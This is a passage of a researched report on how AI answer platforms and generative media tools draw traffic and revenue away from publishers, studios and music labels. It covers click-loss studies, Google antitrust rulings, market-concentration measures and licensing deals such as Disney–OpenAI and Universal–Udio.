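# AI platforms that displace content companies: concentration of power, competition law and governance

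## Content companies, search engines and AI answer platforms

An AI answer platform is a service that responds to its users in generated text, sound or images instead of sending them to a source. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Google runs several: AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its ordinary search results page; AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine in which users can ask follow-up questions; and Gemini, a separate assistant. Content companies, such as newspapers, reference publishers, film studios and record labels, make or own material and earn money from audiences or licences. AI answer platforms draw on this material and increasingly substitute for it. When people get from an AI platform what they used to get from a content company, money and influence can shift to the platform. Courts and regulators in the United States, Britain and the European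 Union are now deciding whether and how to respond.

### Who stood between a work and its audience

For most of the twentieth century, a newspaper was its own distributor. It employed the reporters, ran the presses, organised the delivery vans and sold the advertising, so people who worried about media power focused on owners. According to *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, American antitrust enforcers in the 1990s looked at prices and output, and left concentrated ownership of papers and stations to the broadcasting regulator.

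The internet separated making content from distributing it. Anyone could put an article online for almost nothing, but readers needed a way to find it, and a few firms came to provide one: Google through search, Meta through Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube, which Google owns, for video. In film and music, streaming services such as Netflix and Spotify became the distributors, but they need a licence before they can carry a song or film. A label or studio with a large catalogue can therefore hold out for a better price, and some studios have started their own streaming services.

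News publishers have had no comparable leverage over search engines. *Between the cracks* (Seipp, Helberger and colleagues, 2024), a study of EU media and platform law, cites earlier research in which even large, technically capable news organisations thought they had hardly any leverage over platforms. Small local newspapers presumably have even less.

Google's position in search rests partly on the quality of its search engine and partly on contracts that a court found illegal. In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. In his later opinion on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) explained that roughly half of all US queries went through the search boxes and browsers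 covered by those contracts. He also credited Google with building the best search engine in the industry, and did not treat the contracts as the only reason for its dominance.

### The exchange of content for traffic

On the open web, publishers let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors, and neither side paid the other. Publishers made money by showing those visitors advertising or selling them subscriptions.

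Suppose a regional newspaper posts a report on a plan to close a hospital ward. Google's crawler, Googlebot, finds the report and downloads a copy. Software then analyses the text to determine its subject and stores it in a database, a stage Google calls indexing in its guide for website owners. Some hours later, a resident types the name of the hospital into the search box. Google matches the query against the database and shows a ranked list of links, each with a title and usually a line or two of description. If the resident clicks through to the report, the newspaper can earn money from advertisers who pay to appear beside it. If the resident comes back often enough to reach a limit on free articles, the paper may also gain a subscriber.

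The amounts at stake are large for the firms concerned. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) collected data from a sample of news publishers for its consultation document *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (January 2026). Google Search, including its Discover feed, supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. One publisher projected internally that losing all its organic traffic (visits from unpaid links) would cost it about £5 million a year.

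Yet the exchange was based on custom rather than a contract. Google doesn't charge for crawling, indexing or ranking a page, and guarantees none of them. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, argued in a lawsuit that publishers had joined Google Search on an understanding of reciprocity. According to Search Engine Journal, Google answered that it had never "promised to deliver" traffic. A publisher that loses visitors therefore has no agreed terms to enforce.

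Google had been answering some queries on its own page for years before it introduced AI Overviews. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, lists earlier features, such as Featured Snippets and Knowledge Panels, that showed an excerpt or a fact there and spared some users the click. Singh dates the real break to 2024, when AI Overviews turned Google from an intermediary into a competitor of the sites it indexed. Featured snippets arguably competed with their source pages already, but only where a single passage answered the question. A generated summary can combine several sources and so cover many more kinds of question. Estimates of the resulting loss of visits vary considerably between studies.

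### Training and grounding

AI systems use the hospital report at two separate moments, and most of the legal disputes turn on keeping them apart.

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Gemini, before anyone asks it a question. The model is a program that predicts the next word or word fragment from the text so far, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters by running enormous amounts of text through the model and correcting its predictions. The hospital report would be one document among billions. It would change the parameters slightly, but the finished model would not look it up. Developers often follow this with fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on selected material.

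Grounding happens when a user asks a question. The system searches an index or database, retrieves pages that seem relevant and gives the model their text to base its answer on. If the resident asks an AI assistant when the ward will close, a grounded system can fetch the newspaper's report, give the date and perhaps attach a link.

A model without grounding has no information about events after its training data ends. INET's essay describes a test from October 2025, in which several assistants were asked about the killing of the political commentator Charlie Kirk the month before. Gemini, which grounds its answers in Google's search index, described the event correctly. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude responded as if Kirk were alive; the training data of that version of Claude ran only to January 2025. INET concludes that control of the search index gives Google an edge over rival AI firms.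 The example is better evidence that assistants need grounding than that Google has an edge, since other assistants can search the web through other engines and may not have done so in this test.

Training an AI model draws on a publisher's whole archive, when no reader is asking for information. Grounding relies on fresh or specialised pages and uses them each time someone asks a relevant question, when that person might otherwise have visited the publisher's site. Publishers can also withdraw content more fully from grounding than from training. If a publisher removes a page from an index, the page drops out of later answers once the crawler has returned and registered the change. Google's setting for opting out of training applies to future generations of its Gemini models and does not change existing ones.

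Most AI developers run their own crawlers, which a publisher can block without disappearing from search results. Google is the exception. According to the CMA, Googlebot collects pages for ordinary search links, AI Overviews and AI Mode, services outside search such as the Gemini assistant, and the development of the models behind all of these. Google offers some settings that separate these uses, but a publisher that blocks Googlebot altogether also disappears from Google's search results.

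### Newspapers before AI answers

US newspapers had already lost most of their workforce before AI answers arrived. Readers had moved online, and much of the advertising that once paid for reporting went to Google and Meta. According to INET, newspaper employment fell by 70% between 2006 and 2021, to 104,290 people, before ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. Northwestern University's annual survey of local news, as cited by the Courier-Herald, shows a fall from 365,460 jobs in 2005 to 91,500 in 2024. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, from the newsletter reportearth, gives a preliminary federal figure of 78,800 for December 2025, about 8% lower than a year earlier. The counts differ somewhat, but by any of them most of the loss came before ChatGPT. AI is not the obvious cause of the latest closures either. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that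 Northwestern's researchers counted 170 papers that shut between July 2025 and August 2026. It attributes the closures to shrinking revenue and steep rises in costs, including an increase of nearly 18% in the price of newsprint. Any estimate of AI's effect on newspapers has to separate it from a decline that was already twenty years old.

### Three meanings of concentrated power

People who warn that AI will concentrate power may mean that a few firms hold very high market shares, that one buyer can dictate terms to its suppliers, or that a few firms shape what the public reads. These conditions often occur together, but a remedy for one may not fix the others.

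Market shares are the easiest to measure. The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each firm's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. Two extreme cases give a feel for the scale:

- 50 equal firms with 2% each: 50 × 2² = 200
- one firm with 90%: 90² = 8,100, before adding anything for its rivals

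The index ranges from near zero in a market with many small firms to 10,000 in a monopoly. US agencies consider a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 highly concentrated, according to the Department of Justice's guide *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. Google's share of US general search queries, 89.2% according to Singh, alone contributes nearly 8,000 points.

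A high market share suggests market power but does not prove it. Market power is a firm's ability to set worse terms than competition would allow without losing most of its business. Where a service is free, worse terms can mean more advertising or poorer results. A firm with a huge share may have little market power if customers can leave easily and new competitors keep entering the market. In his 2025 opinion, for example, Mehta cited OpenAI's calculation that it held about 85% of the US market for AI assistants in December 2024. A share that large would put the index above 7,000, but Mehta still found the field highly competitive, with many new entrants and plenty of capital.

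Monopsony power is market power held by a buyer, as when forty fishing boats can land their catch at only one cannery. Singh argues that Google has this power over publishers. In this view, Google acquires their content for two distinct purposes, search indexing and AI, and can insist on the AI use because publishers cannot do without search indexing. The argument depends on treating the visits Google sends them as payment, since Google pays most publishers no money for their content. If it holds, the number of AI assistants on the market matters less than one might expect, because every newspaper could still rely on one search engine for its readers even if six assistants split users evenly.

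Influence over the public is harder to measure. Seipp and colleagues use the term "opinion power" for the capacity to influence how individuals and the public form their views, and they treat it as distinct from economic power but closely linked to it. European laws on media concentration aim to disperse this power and so protect media pluralism, meaning the availability of many independent sources and viewpoints, none of which can dominate public debate. Revenue is a poor guide to opinion power, because a service that earns almost nothing from news may still select the three sources used for an answer that millions of people read about an election.

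The word "gatekeeper" appears in arguments about all of these. It ordinarily means a firm that others must go through to reach their audience or customers, but under the EU's Digital Markets Act it is also a formal legal status that brings special duties. Britain has a similar category, strategic market status, which the CMA gave Google in general search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. Seipp and colleagues think the term "gatekeeper" understates these companies' role, because they now also supply much of the computing infrastructure and many of the AI tools that newsrooms use to produce their work.

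### Two opposed expectations

Some expect AI to break up old monopolies. For more than a decade nobody managed to challenge Google in search, but then tens of millions of people began asking chatbots questions they would earlier have typed into a search engine. Mehta wrote that AI technologies "may yet prove to be game changers", and this influenced the decision not to order a break-up of Google. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, had testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* goes further, arguing that helping rivals build conventional search engines is beside the point because few firms are now likely to try.

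By contrast, others expect AI to move control into fewer hands. INET's essay predicts fewer independent publishers and less investigative reporting if Google, Meta and a few other companies keep their hold on how people find information. Singh's account of Google's hold over publishers and Mehta's findings both give this view some support. Mehta found that Google's US search queries had risen by 1.5 to 2% since AI Overviews appeared, and thought the feature had potentially strengthened Google's position in search. This is compatible with Cue's testimony, which concerned only one browser.

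Much of the disagreement is over whether Google's advantages in search carry over into AI. Mehta took the possibility seriously enough to extend the remedies to the Gemini app, barring Google from exclusive distribution contracts for it. New entrants could take users from Google and still answer their questions without sending readers to publishers or paying them.

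## How an AI answer replaces a visit to its source

A publisher loses a visit when someone who would have opened its page reads an AI answer instead. These lost visits leave no record, so researchers estimate them by comparing searches with and without an AI answer, or sites that the answers draw on with sites that they leave out. The results range from a large loss of clicks to a gain in activity on Reddit, partly because the researchers measured different things.

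### From the query to the click

A resident who wants to know when the hospital ward will close types the question into Google. Google finds matching pages, as for any search, and its systems then determine whether to add an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes Google as saying that this happens when a generated answer adds something to the ordinary results and Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". The overview is a short summary that a language model writes based on the retrieved pages, with links to some of them. Google usually puts it above the ordinary results.

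If the summary gives the closing date, the resident can stop there. The newspaper gets a visit only if the resident follows a link in the summary or scrolls down to the ordinary result. People rarely follow the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US users, who clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews.

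With AI Mode, the resident can then ask where the ward's patients will be treated and get another answer. In ordinary search, the resident would have entered a second query, and the new list of links would have given the newspaper another chance to gain a reader.

A person who asks a standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT doesn't go through a search engine. The chatbot may search the web and link to what it finds, or it may answer from its training alone, with no source to link to. Publishers can lose visits because the chatbot may send few people to their sites and because its users may make fewer of the ordinary searches that used to bring visitors.

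### An experiment that hid the overviews

The cleanest test would be for Google to switch off overviews for a random set of users and count their clicks. Google has presumably done this, but outside researchers can't. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, instead used a Chrome extension that could change the results page before the user saw it.

They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The researchers tracked the 1,065 who qualified for up to two weeks each, between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The software assigned them at random to three groups:

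- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people had every AI Overview removed, and the other results moved up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to their searches or weren't sure. Since people were assigned to groups at random, any difference in clicks beyond random variation should come from the overviews.

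The first draft, from April 2026, reported 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when the overview was shown. These counts cover unpaid links, including those inside the overview. Agarwal and Sen revised the figures slightly in June. According to PPC Land, a trade news site for online marketers, the new version reports 0.62 clicks without overviews and 0.37 with them, a fall of 39.8%. Without overviews, 54% of these searches ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 73% with overviews. Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably. The two groups behaved alike on searches for which Google had produced no overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

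The fall of 39.8% applies only to searches that produce an overview, about 41% of the total in the revised version. For 1,000 searches, the arithmetic runs as follows:

- searches with an overview: 1,000 × 0.41 = 410
- clicks from these with overviews shown: 410 × 0.37 ≈ 152
- clicks from these with overviews hidden: 410 × 0.62 ≈ 254
- clicks lost: about 102

The April figures give nearly the same result, about 97 clicks lost on 420 searches. People who saw Google as usual made about 530 clicks per 1,000 searches of all kinds, so without overviews they would have made around 630. Websites as a whole therefore lost about 16% of their clicks from Google, well below 40%. The loss would grow if Google showed overviews on more searches and each overview still prevented as many clicks.

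Google put more than 87% of overviews at the very top of the page, and hiding those raised clicks by 88%. Hiding overviews further down made no measurable difference. The top-ranked ordinary result lost the most clicks. Moving overviews down the page might not prevent the loss, because Google chooses where each one goes and may put them lower on searches where people would click through anyway.

The type of search mattered as well. Searches for information made up 71% of the total, and on these people made about 0.26 fewer clicks when an overview appeared. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something, though they had fewer such searches to analyze. A newspaper's explainer on hospital closures is presumably more likely to lose visits to an overview than its home page is.

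People sent to AI Mode clicked even less, at 0.36 clicks per search against 0.53 for those who saw Google as usual. This probably understates the difference, because a whole conversation counted as one search. However, many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may not be typical, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

Hiding the overviews did not make people less satisfied with Google. People with and without the overviews rated their overall satisfaction at about 4 out of 5, and they rated the quality of information and the ease of finding it almost identically. In an interview with Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal warned that a survey taken after two weeks could miss a small gain in convenience. The survey could detect large differences, since people sent to AI Mode rated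 their satisfaction more than a point lower.

The experiment was limited to paid volunteers on desktop computers, even though much searching happens on phones, and it did not measure publishers' revenue. Two weeks is also short, but the researchers then swapped the first two groups and got consistent results. Sen thought the effect could weaken over time if people learn to scroll past overviews, or strengthen if Google moves everyone towards something like AI Mode.

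### What the earlier click figures could and couldn't show

Before this experiment, the debate relied on comparisons between searches that produced an overview and searches that didn't. Fortune (2025) reported a Pew Research Center finding that 8% of users clicked an ordinary link when a summary appeared, about half the usual rate. Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of queries skewed. One reasonable worry is that Google may show overviews mostly on simple questions, which wouldn't have led to many clicks anyway.

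In the April draft of Agarwal and Sen's paper, searches that would have produced an overview averaged 0.61 clicks when the extension hid it, compared with 0.66 for other searches in the same group. In this sample at least, the type of query therefore explains little of the gap in clicks between searches with and without an overview.

Raw counts of zero-click searches are less informative, because many of those searches would never have produced a visit. The marketing research firm SparkToro found that up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. In the experiment, 54% of the affected searches ended without a visit even when AI overviews were hidden.

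The industry's figures also disagree on the trend. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, estimated that overviews cut clicks to top-ranked pages by 34.5% in April 2025 and by 58% in February 2026. Its competitor Semrush found that the zero-click rate for search terms with overviews fell from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% that October, AdExchanger reported. As Google extends overviews to new kinds of search, the mix of searches behind each average changes, so neither series shows whether individual users have changed their habits.

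### Google's claim that the remaining clicks are better

Google says publishers should consider the value of their visits as well as the number. Liz Reid, who runs its search products, has said that overviews lead to "higher-quality clicks" from people who are more ready to buy and who stay longer. In this view, overviews mostly remove visits in which someone glances at a page and leaves.

If that were right, the remaining visits should be better on average. Suppose 62 people click through to websites when there are no overviews, and half of them, 31, leave at once. If overviews removed 25 visits, all by people who would have left at once, only 6 of the remaining 37 visitors would do so. The share who leave at once would drop from 50% to 16%.

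Agarwal and Sen found no evidence of this. They compared how often people returned to the results page, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they spent on the page. None of these measures differed meaningfully between people who saw overviews and people who didn't. People seem to have been about as engaged in the visits that overviews removed as in those that remained. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that publishers are losing only worthless traffic. It is weaker evidence about visitors' readiness to buy, because the researchers did not track purchases or subscriptions.

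Overviews could also offset lost clicks by encouraging people to search more, and the small rise in US queries that Judge Mehta noted might be a sign of this. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 2% rise. In the April draft, people without overviews made about 5 fewer searches over two weeks, from a base of 98, with a margin of error of roughly 17. Even a 2% rise would recover only about 11 of the 102 clicks lost per 1,000 searches.

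### Wikipedia and the 15% figure

The average loss across the web is a poor guide to the loss at any one site. Wikipedia is a useful case because it publishes detailed traffic data. AI Overviews also cite it often, so it has as good a chance as any site of gaining visitors from the links.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, took advantage of the fact that Google introduced overviews in the United States first. They compared English articles with articles on the same subjects in German and French, before and after May 2024, when overviews became standard for American users. The method, known as difference-in-differences, uses the other language to estimate what would have happened to English traffic anyway. Suppose search visits to a set of German articles fell from 100,000 to 98,000, while visits to the English versions fell from 1,000,000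 to 926,000:

- German articles kept 98,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.98 of their visits
- English articles kept 926,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.926
- relative change: 0.926 ÷ 0.98 − 1 ≈ −5.5%

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English search traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, with around half a million articles in each comparison. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month, not counting any further pages those visitors would have read.

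The figure of 15%, which other researchers still quote, comes from the February 2026 version of the paper. That version counted all page views, including those that did not come from search engines, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. The October version counts only visits that arrive directly from search engines. The choice of comparison language also makes a large difference. Against Japanese, the new analysis gives a fall of 16.5%. The paper treats this result only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition has a rather different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period.

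The estimate of about 5% is better supported because two separate comparisons produced it, but it still depends on the assumption that English traffic would otherwise have followed German and French traffic. In a test of this assumption, the result held when the trends drifted apart after the launch by up to 40% of the largest earlier divergence for German, or 35% for French, but a larger drift could eliminate it.

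### Reddit and the discovery effect

AI answers can also bring people to a site they wouldn't otherwise have found. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, looked for this effect on Reddit, a discussion site made up of separate communities. They studied 70,683 general communities, which Google's AI Overviews can cite. Their comparison group was 34,329 adult communities, which Google lists in ordinary search results but does not let AI Overviews refer to.

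The comparison starts on August 15, 2024, when Google extended AI overviews from the United States to six more countries. Over the following year, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, or nearly 13 extra comments a day in the average community. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the growth came mainly from new participants.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. The replacement effect occurs when a summary gives people all they wanted, so they have no reason to visit the source. The discovery effect occurs when a summary draws attention to a source whose value it can't reproduce. For example, a summary can fully answer a question about the capital of France, but someone who asks what it's like to live in Paris may see a Reddit thread mentioned in the overview and go to read it or join in.

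A language model sorted the communities into two types to test the idea. A community counted as fact-based if a visitor could get most of its value from the posts, without reading comments or taking part, and as experience-based otherwise. Fact-based communities gained about 7.7 comments a day and experience-based ones about 17.6. The gap fits the theory, but it is measured in comments rather than percentages, so part of it could reflect experience-based communities being busier to begin with.

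The gain shrank after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. The paper's estimates through December 2025 add up to a drop from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than 5 in experience-based communities, and from nearly 8 to just under 5 in fact-based ones. The advantage of being experience-based therefore disappeared for comments, while for the number of people commenting it shrank by 59%. Zhang and colleagues think AI Mode can answer the follow-up questions that used to send people to the discussion itself. They note that the gain held steady until July 2025 and dropped only after the launch, which would be odd if the only cause were growing trust in AI answers.

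The Reddit result is less secure than that of the browser extension experiment, because anything else that helped general communities more than adult ones after August 2024 would look like an effect of AI Overviews. The study checked three earlier events, including Reddit's licensing deal with Google, and found no jump in favour of the general communities. But by its own test, the result for comments would lose statistical significance if other causes had made the two groups diverge by more than 30% of their largest earlier divergence. The study also counted comments, not visits, and Reddit could gain commenters while losing people who only wanted a quick answer.

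### Why the three results differ

The gap between Agarwal and Sen's 40% and the Wikipedia study's 5% comes largely from what each pair of researchers divided by. Agarwal and Sen looked only at searches for which Google had produced an overview. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan looked at all search visits to English Wikipedia, including visits from countries that did not yet have overviews and from searches that did not produce one. Suppose 40% of those visits came from the United States, and Google showed an overview on 30% of the searches behind them. If each overview cut visits by 40%, the total would fall by:

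0.40 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 4.8%

The first two shares are invented, but they show that a large effect per overview can still mean a small effect on a site's total traffic.

Reddit has a different kind of content, and its growth was measured differently. Agarwal and Sen's average covers thousands of websites, so a few could still have gained. Most of Reddit's growth also came before AI Mode launched, while the experiment took place several months after the launch.

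The Wikipedia result is probably the better guide for news publishers. Zhang and colleagues group news and sports scores with reference material, as content that a summary can largely replace. Reviews, advice columns and personal essays are more like Reddit discussions, though nobody has yet shown that AI answers bring them readers.

### What standalone chatbots do to search and to websites

Chatbots send far fewer visitors to websites than search engines do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied the browsing records of US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Households visited an outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through from it in those ten months.

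The comparison is imperfect because people also use ChatGPT for jobs such as drafting a letter, which would never have sent them to a newspaper. A session can also contain several questions, each of which might have been a separate Google search. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people typed, so they used the other sites each household was visiting at the time as a rough guide to the task. Adjusting for this hardly narrowed the gap.

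ChatGPT sent 1.2 billion visits to publishers' sites between September and November 2025, up 52% on a year earlier, according to figures reported by AdExchanger. But chatbots still account for less than 1% of publishers' page views, according to AllMind AI's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, a summary of data from the analytics firm Chartbeat. Shi and colleagues found that the share of referrals going to websites that depend on advertising was 27.5 percentage points lower for ChatGPT than for Google.

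Chatbots may also reduce ordinary searching, but this is harder to establish. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) followed households that took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023, before ChatGPT had its own search feature. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, they found that total searches fell by roughly 20%. In the later data, Shi and colleagues saw searches rise for the first few weeks after a household began using ChatGPT regularly, then fall to about 39% below the earlier average after about five months. But people choose when to start using a chatbot, perhaps often because their needs have changed, and those changed needs alone could alter how much they search.

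To get around this, Shi and colleagues studied a change that users did not choose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account used it more afterwards, but their ordinary searches showed no detectable change overall. The lighter searchers among them cut their searches by about 36%. So chatbots seem to replace search for some people, but the evidence for an effect on the average household is much weaker. ChatGPT has grown a great deal since. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only requests that led it to search the web.

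The clearest damage to a single site is at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. New questions fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), whom Zhang and colleagues cite. Programming questions suit a chatbot because the user can often run the suggested code and see at once whether it works. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline at Stack Overflow but no comparable one on Reddit, and attributed the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. Stack Overflow loses content as well as visits, because its users write that content and a question put to ChatGPT in private leaves no public answer for the next person to find.

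### Whether small or large sites lose most

Small publishers appear to be losing the largest share of their search traffic. According to Chartbeat data reported by AllMind AI, Google search referrals fell 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. These raw declines include the effects of changes to Google's rankings and readers' shifting habits, and nobody has worked out how much of the difference between publishers is due to AI.

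Padilla and colleagues found that people browsed the web less after they started using chatbots, and that most of the decline was at smaller websites. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that AI search linked to obscure sites significantly less often than traditional search did.

Shi and colleagues, however, found that ChatGPT spread its referrals over more sites than Google, which sends a great deal of traffic to large sites such as Reddit, Amazon and TikTok. Converted to the usual 10,000-point scale, the HHI of referrals was about 55 for ChatGPT and 191 for Google. But a small site can receive a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's and still lose visitors overall, because ChatGPT sends so few. On Reddit, comments rose by around half in the smaller communities and by only 10% in the largest. Those small communities all belong to one large company, though,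 so their growth doesn't help an independent site that covers the same subject.

Individual cases are hard to interpret. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the travel blog The Planet D lost 90% of its traffic after AI Overviews launched, and then shut down. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, though about two thirds of that period had passed before overviews became standard for American users.

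## Film, music and video: cheap production, licences and mergers

AI firms can replace a news report more easily than a well-known film or song. Someone who wants to know when a hospital ward will close can get the date from any reliable source, but someone who wants to watch a Harry Potter film probably won't accept a different film about wizards. AI firms have a better chance of replacing content that people choose without caring who made it, such as background music, filler clips in a social media feed or a stock photograph of an office.

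Generative AI makes film, music and video much cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to watch or listen. As the supply of new work grows, the recommendation systems that choose what people see become more important. Well-known characters, singers' voices and large catalogues of recordings also become more valuable, because an AI firm that copies them without permission risks a lawsuit. The companies that own them can license them, refuse to do so, or merge with one another.

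### A model of cheap production

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, set out a model of what happens to creators when AI becomes a cheap alternative to human work. Each creator has a fixed level of skill and can make a work by hand, use AI or give up. The two methods of production have different costs:

- by hand: cost = ½γq²
- with AI: cost = c·q + κ, up to a maximum quality

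Here q is the quality of the work, γ sets how quickly human effort becomes expensive, c is the small running cost of AI, and κ is the fixed cost of setting it up. In the baseline, c = 0.05, κ = 0.10, and AI can reach only 65% of the best human quality.

Suppose γ is 2, a value chosen here for illustration. A work of quality 0.65 then costs 0.42 to make by hand and 0.13 with AI. A work of quality 0.70 is better than the AI can produce and costs 0.49 by hand. A creator would make it only if buyers paid at least 0.36 more for a barely noticeable improvement. Most buyers won't, so nobody supplies work just above the AI's limit, a gap Zhang and Zhang call a "middle-class hollow". The least skilled creators leave the market, those in the middle switch to AI, and the most skilled continue by hand.

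Consumers gain from lower prices, but they also have to search through more AI material. The model subtracts a penalty for this searching from everyone's benefit, including that of people who buy only human work. If the penalty is large enough, more AI content makes consumers and producers worse off overall.

In the baseline, the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4% to 48.2%. The share who buy human work falls only from 14.4% to 12.8%, so most AI sales go to people who previously bought nothing. Human creators also have to cut their price from 2.32 to 2.00, and the two changes together reduce their revenue by about 23%.

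A separate simulation includes 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers, and runs for 200 periods. The number of active human creators falls almost to zero between periods 40 and 60, because incomes drop faster than people can learn new skills. About 18% of the original number eventually remain, mostly by moving from technical work to more creative work.

Two assumptions protect the human creators at the top. AI quality is limited, and without that limit AI could improve enough to compete with them. Buyers are also assumed to pay premiums for better work that rise faster than the cost of making it. Zhang and Zhang deliberately searched for settings in which some human creators would survive and others would not, so the survival rate is not an independent prediction.

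The model also predicts greater concentration, with the HHI rising from 174 to 1,462 on the usual 10,000-point scale. The direction is plausible, but the number is hard to interpret. Human creators end up with 16.4% of the market, and if the three AI models split the rest evenly, they alone would contribute about 2,330 points. The reported HHI must be based on some other way of counting sellers or shares, which the paper doesn't explain. Because the simulation starts with only three AI models, it also can't show whether competition among AI firms would keep concentration down.

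Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, reaches a different split without assuming that AI work is worse. In this model AI is free to use, but it produces some types of content more often than viewers want them. A work's earnings, before the platform takes its cut, depend on how many viewers and works there are of that type:

earnings per work = (viewers ÷ works)^α

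With α = 0.5, a type that attracts 4% of viewers and makes up 1% of works earns 2 per work. If AI-made works raise that type's share to 16% of works, each work earns 0.5. Making something by hand costs money, so people do it only for types that AI undersupplies. Human work therefore survives in those niches, whereas in Zhang and Zhang's model it survives at the top of the quality range.

The platform loses revenue as the mix of content drifts from what viewers want. Chaimanowong shows that the platform can raise its profit by paying some creators extra, without having to detect which works are AI-made. This gives platforms a commercial reason to support human creators, but it also lets them choose whom to support. The result depends on AI users accepting whatever the system produces. If they can easily steer it towards a niche, human creators will have fewer gaps to fill.

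Neither model includes ownership of characters or catalogues. In practice, that ownership has shaped most of the deals between AI firms and entertainment companies.

### Sora and the Disney licence

OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025. Users could type a description, receive a short video with sound and share it in a scrolling feed. At first, studios that didn't want their characters in these videos had to ask OpenAI to keep them out. Hollywood objected, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control.

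On 11 December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licence. Sora users would be able to put more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars in their videos, but not actors' faces or voices. Disney would show a selection of the videos on Disney+ and become a large customer for OpenAI's other tools. It would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later.

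Disney would have invested cash in OpenAI in return for a stake in a possible competitor and some say over how people used Disney's characters. OpenAI would have distributed those characters, and Disney+ would have distributed videos made with Sora.

Little of this happened. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and Disney dropped the investment before completing it. Sora lasted about six months and displaced no studio. Its closure is weak evidence about demand for AI video in general, because video is expensive to generate and OpenAI had other uses for its computing power.

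### Vibes and Meta's existing audience

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in its Meta AI app on 25 September 2025. Users could make a video or alter someone else's, then post the result to Instagram or Facebook. In February 2026, Meta said it was testing Vibes as a separate app.

Meta didn't need a studio deal to find an audience for Vibes, because it already had billions of users and its own recommendation systems. Some of the early videos came from models made by Midjourney, an AI firm that Disney and Universal were already suing over copyright. Vibes competes for people's time with television and film, and also with the videos that human creators post to Instagram. If Vibes mainly replaces the creators' videos, Meta gains cheaper material for an audience it already controls, and independent creators lose out rather than studios.

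### Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio generate complete songs, including vocals, from a written description. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in June 2024 for allegedly training on their recordings without permission.

Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025. Udio agreed to pay an undisclosed sum and to take licences for a new subscription service, planned for 2026, in which users could make and alter music. The songs would stay inside the service, and Udio stopped letting users download what they had made. Warner settled with Udio the following month.

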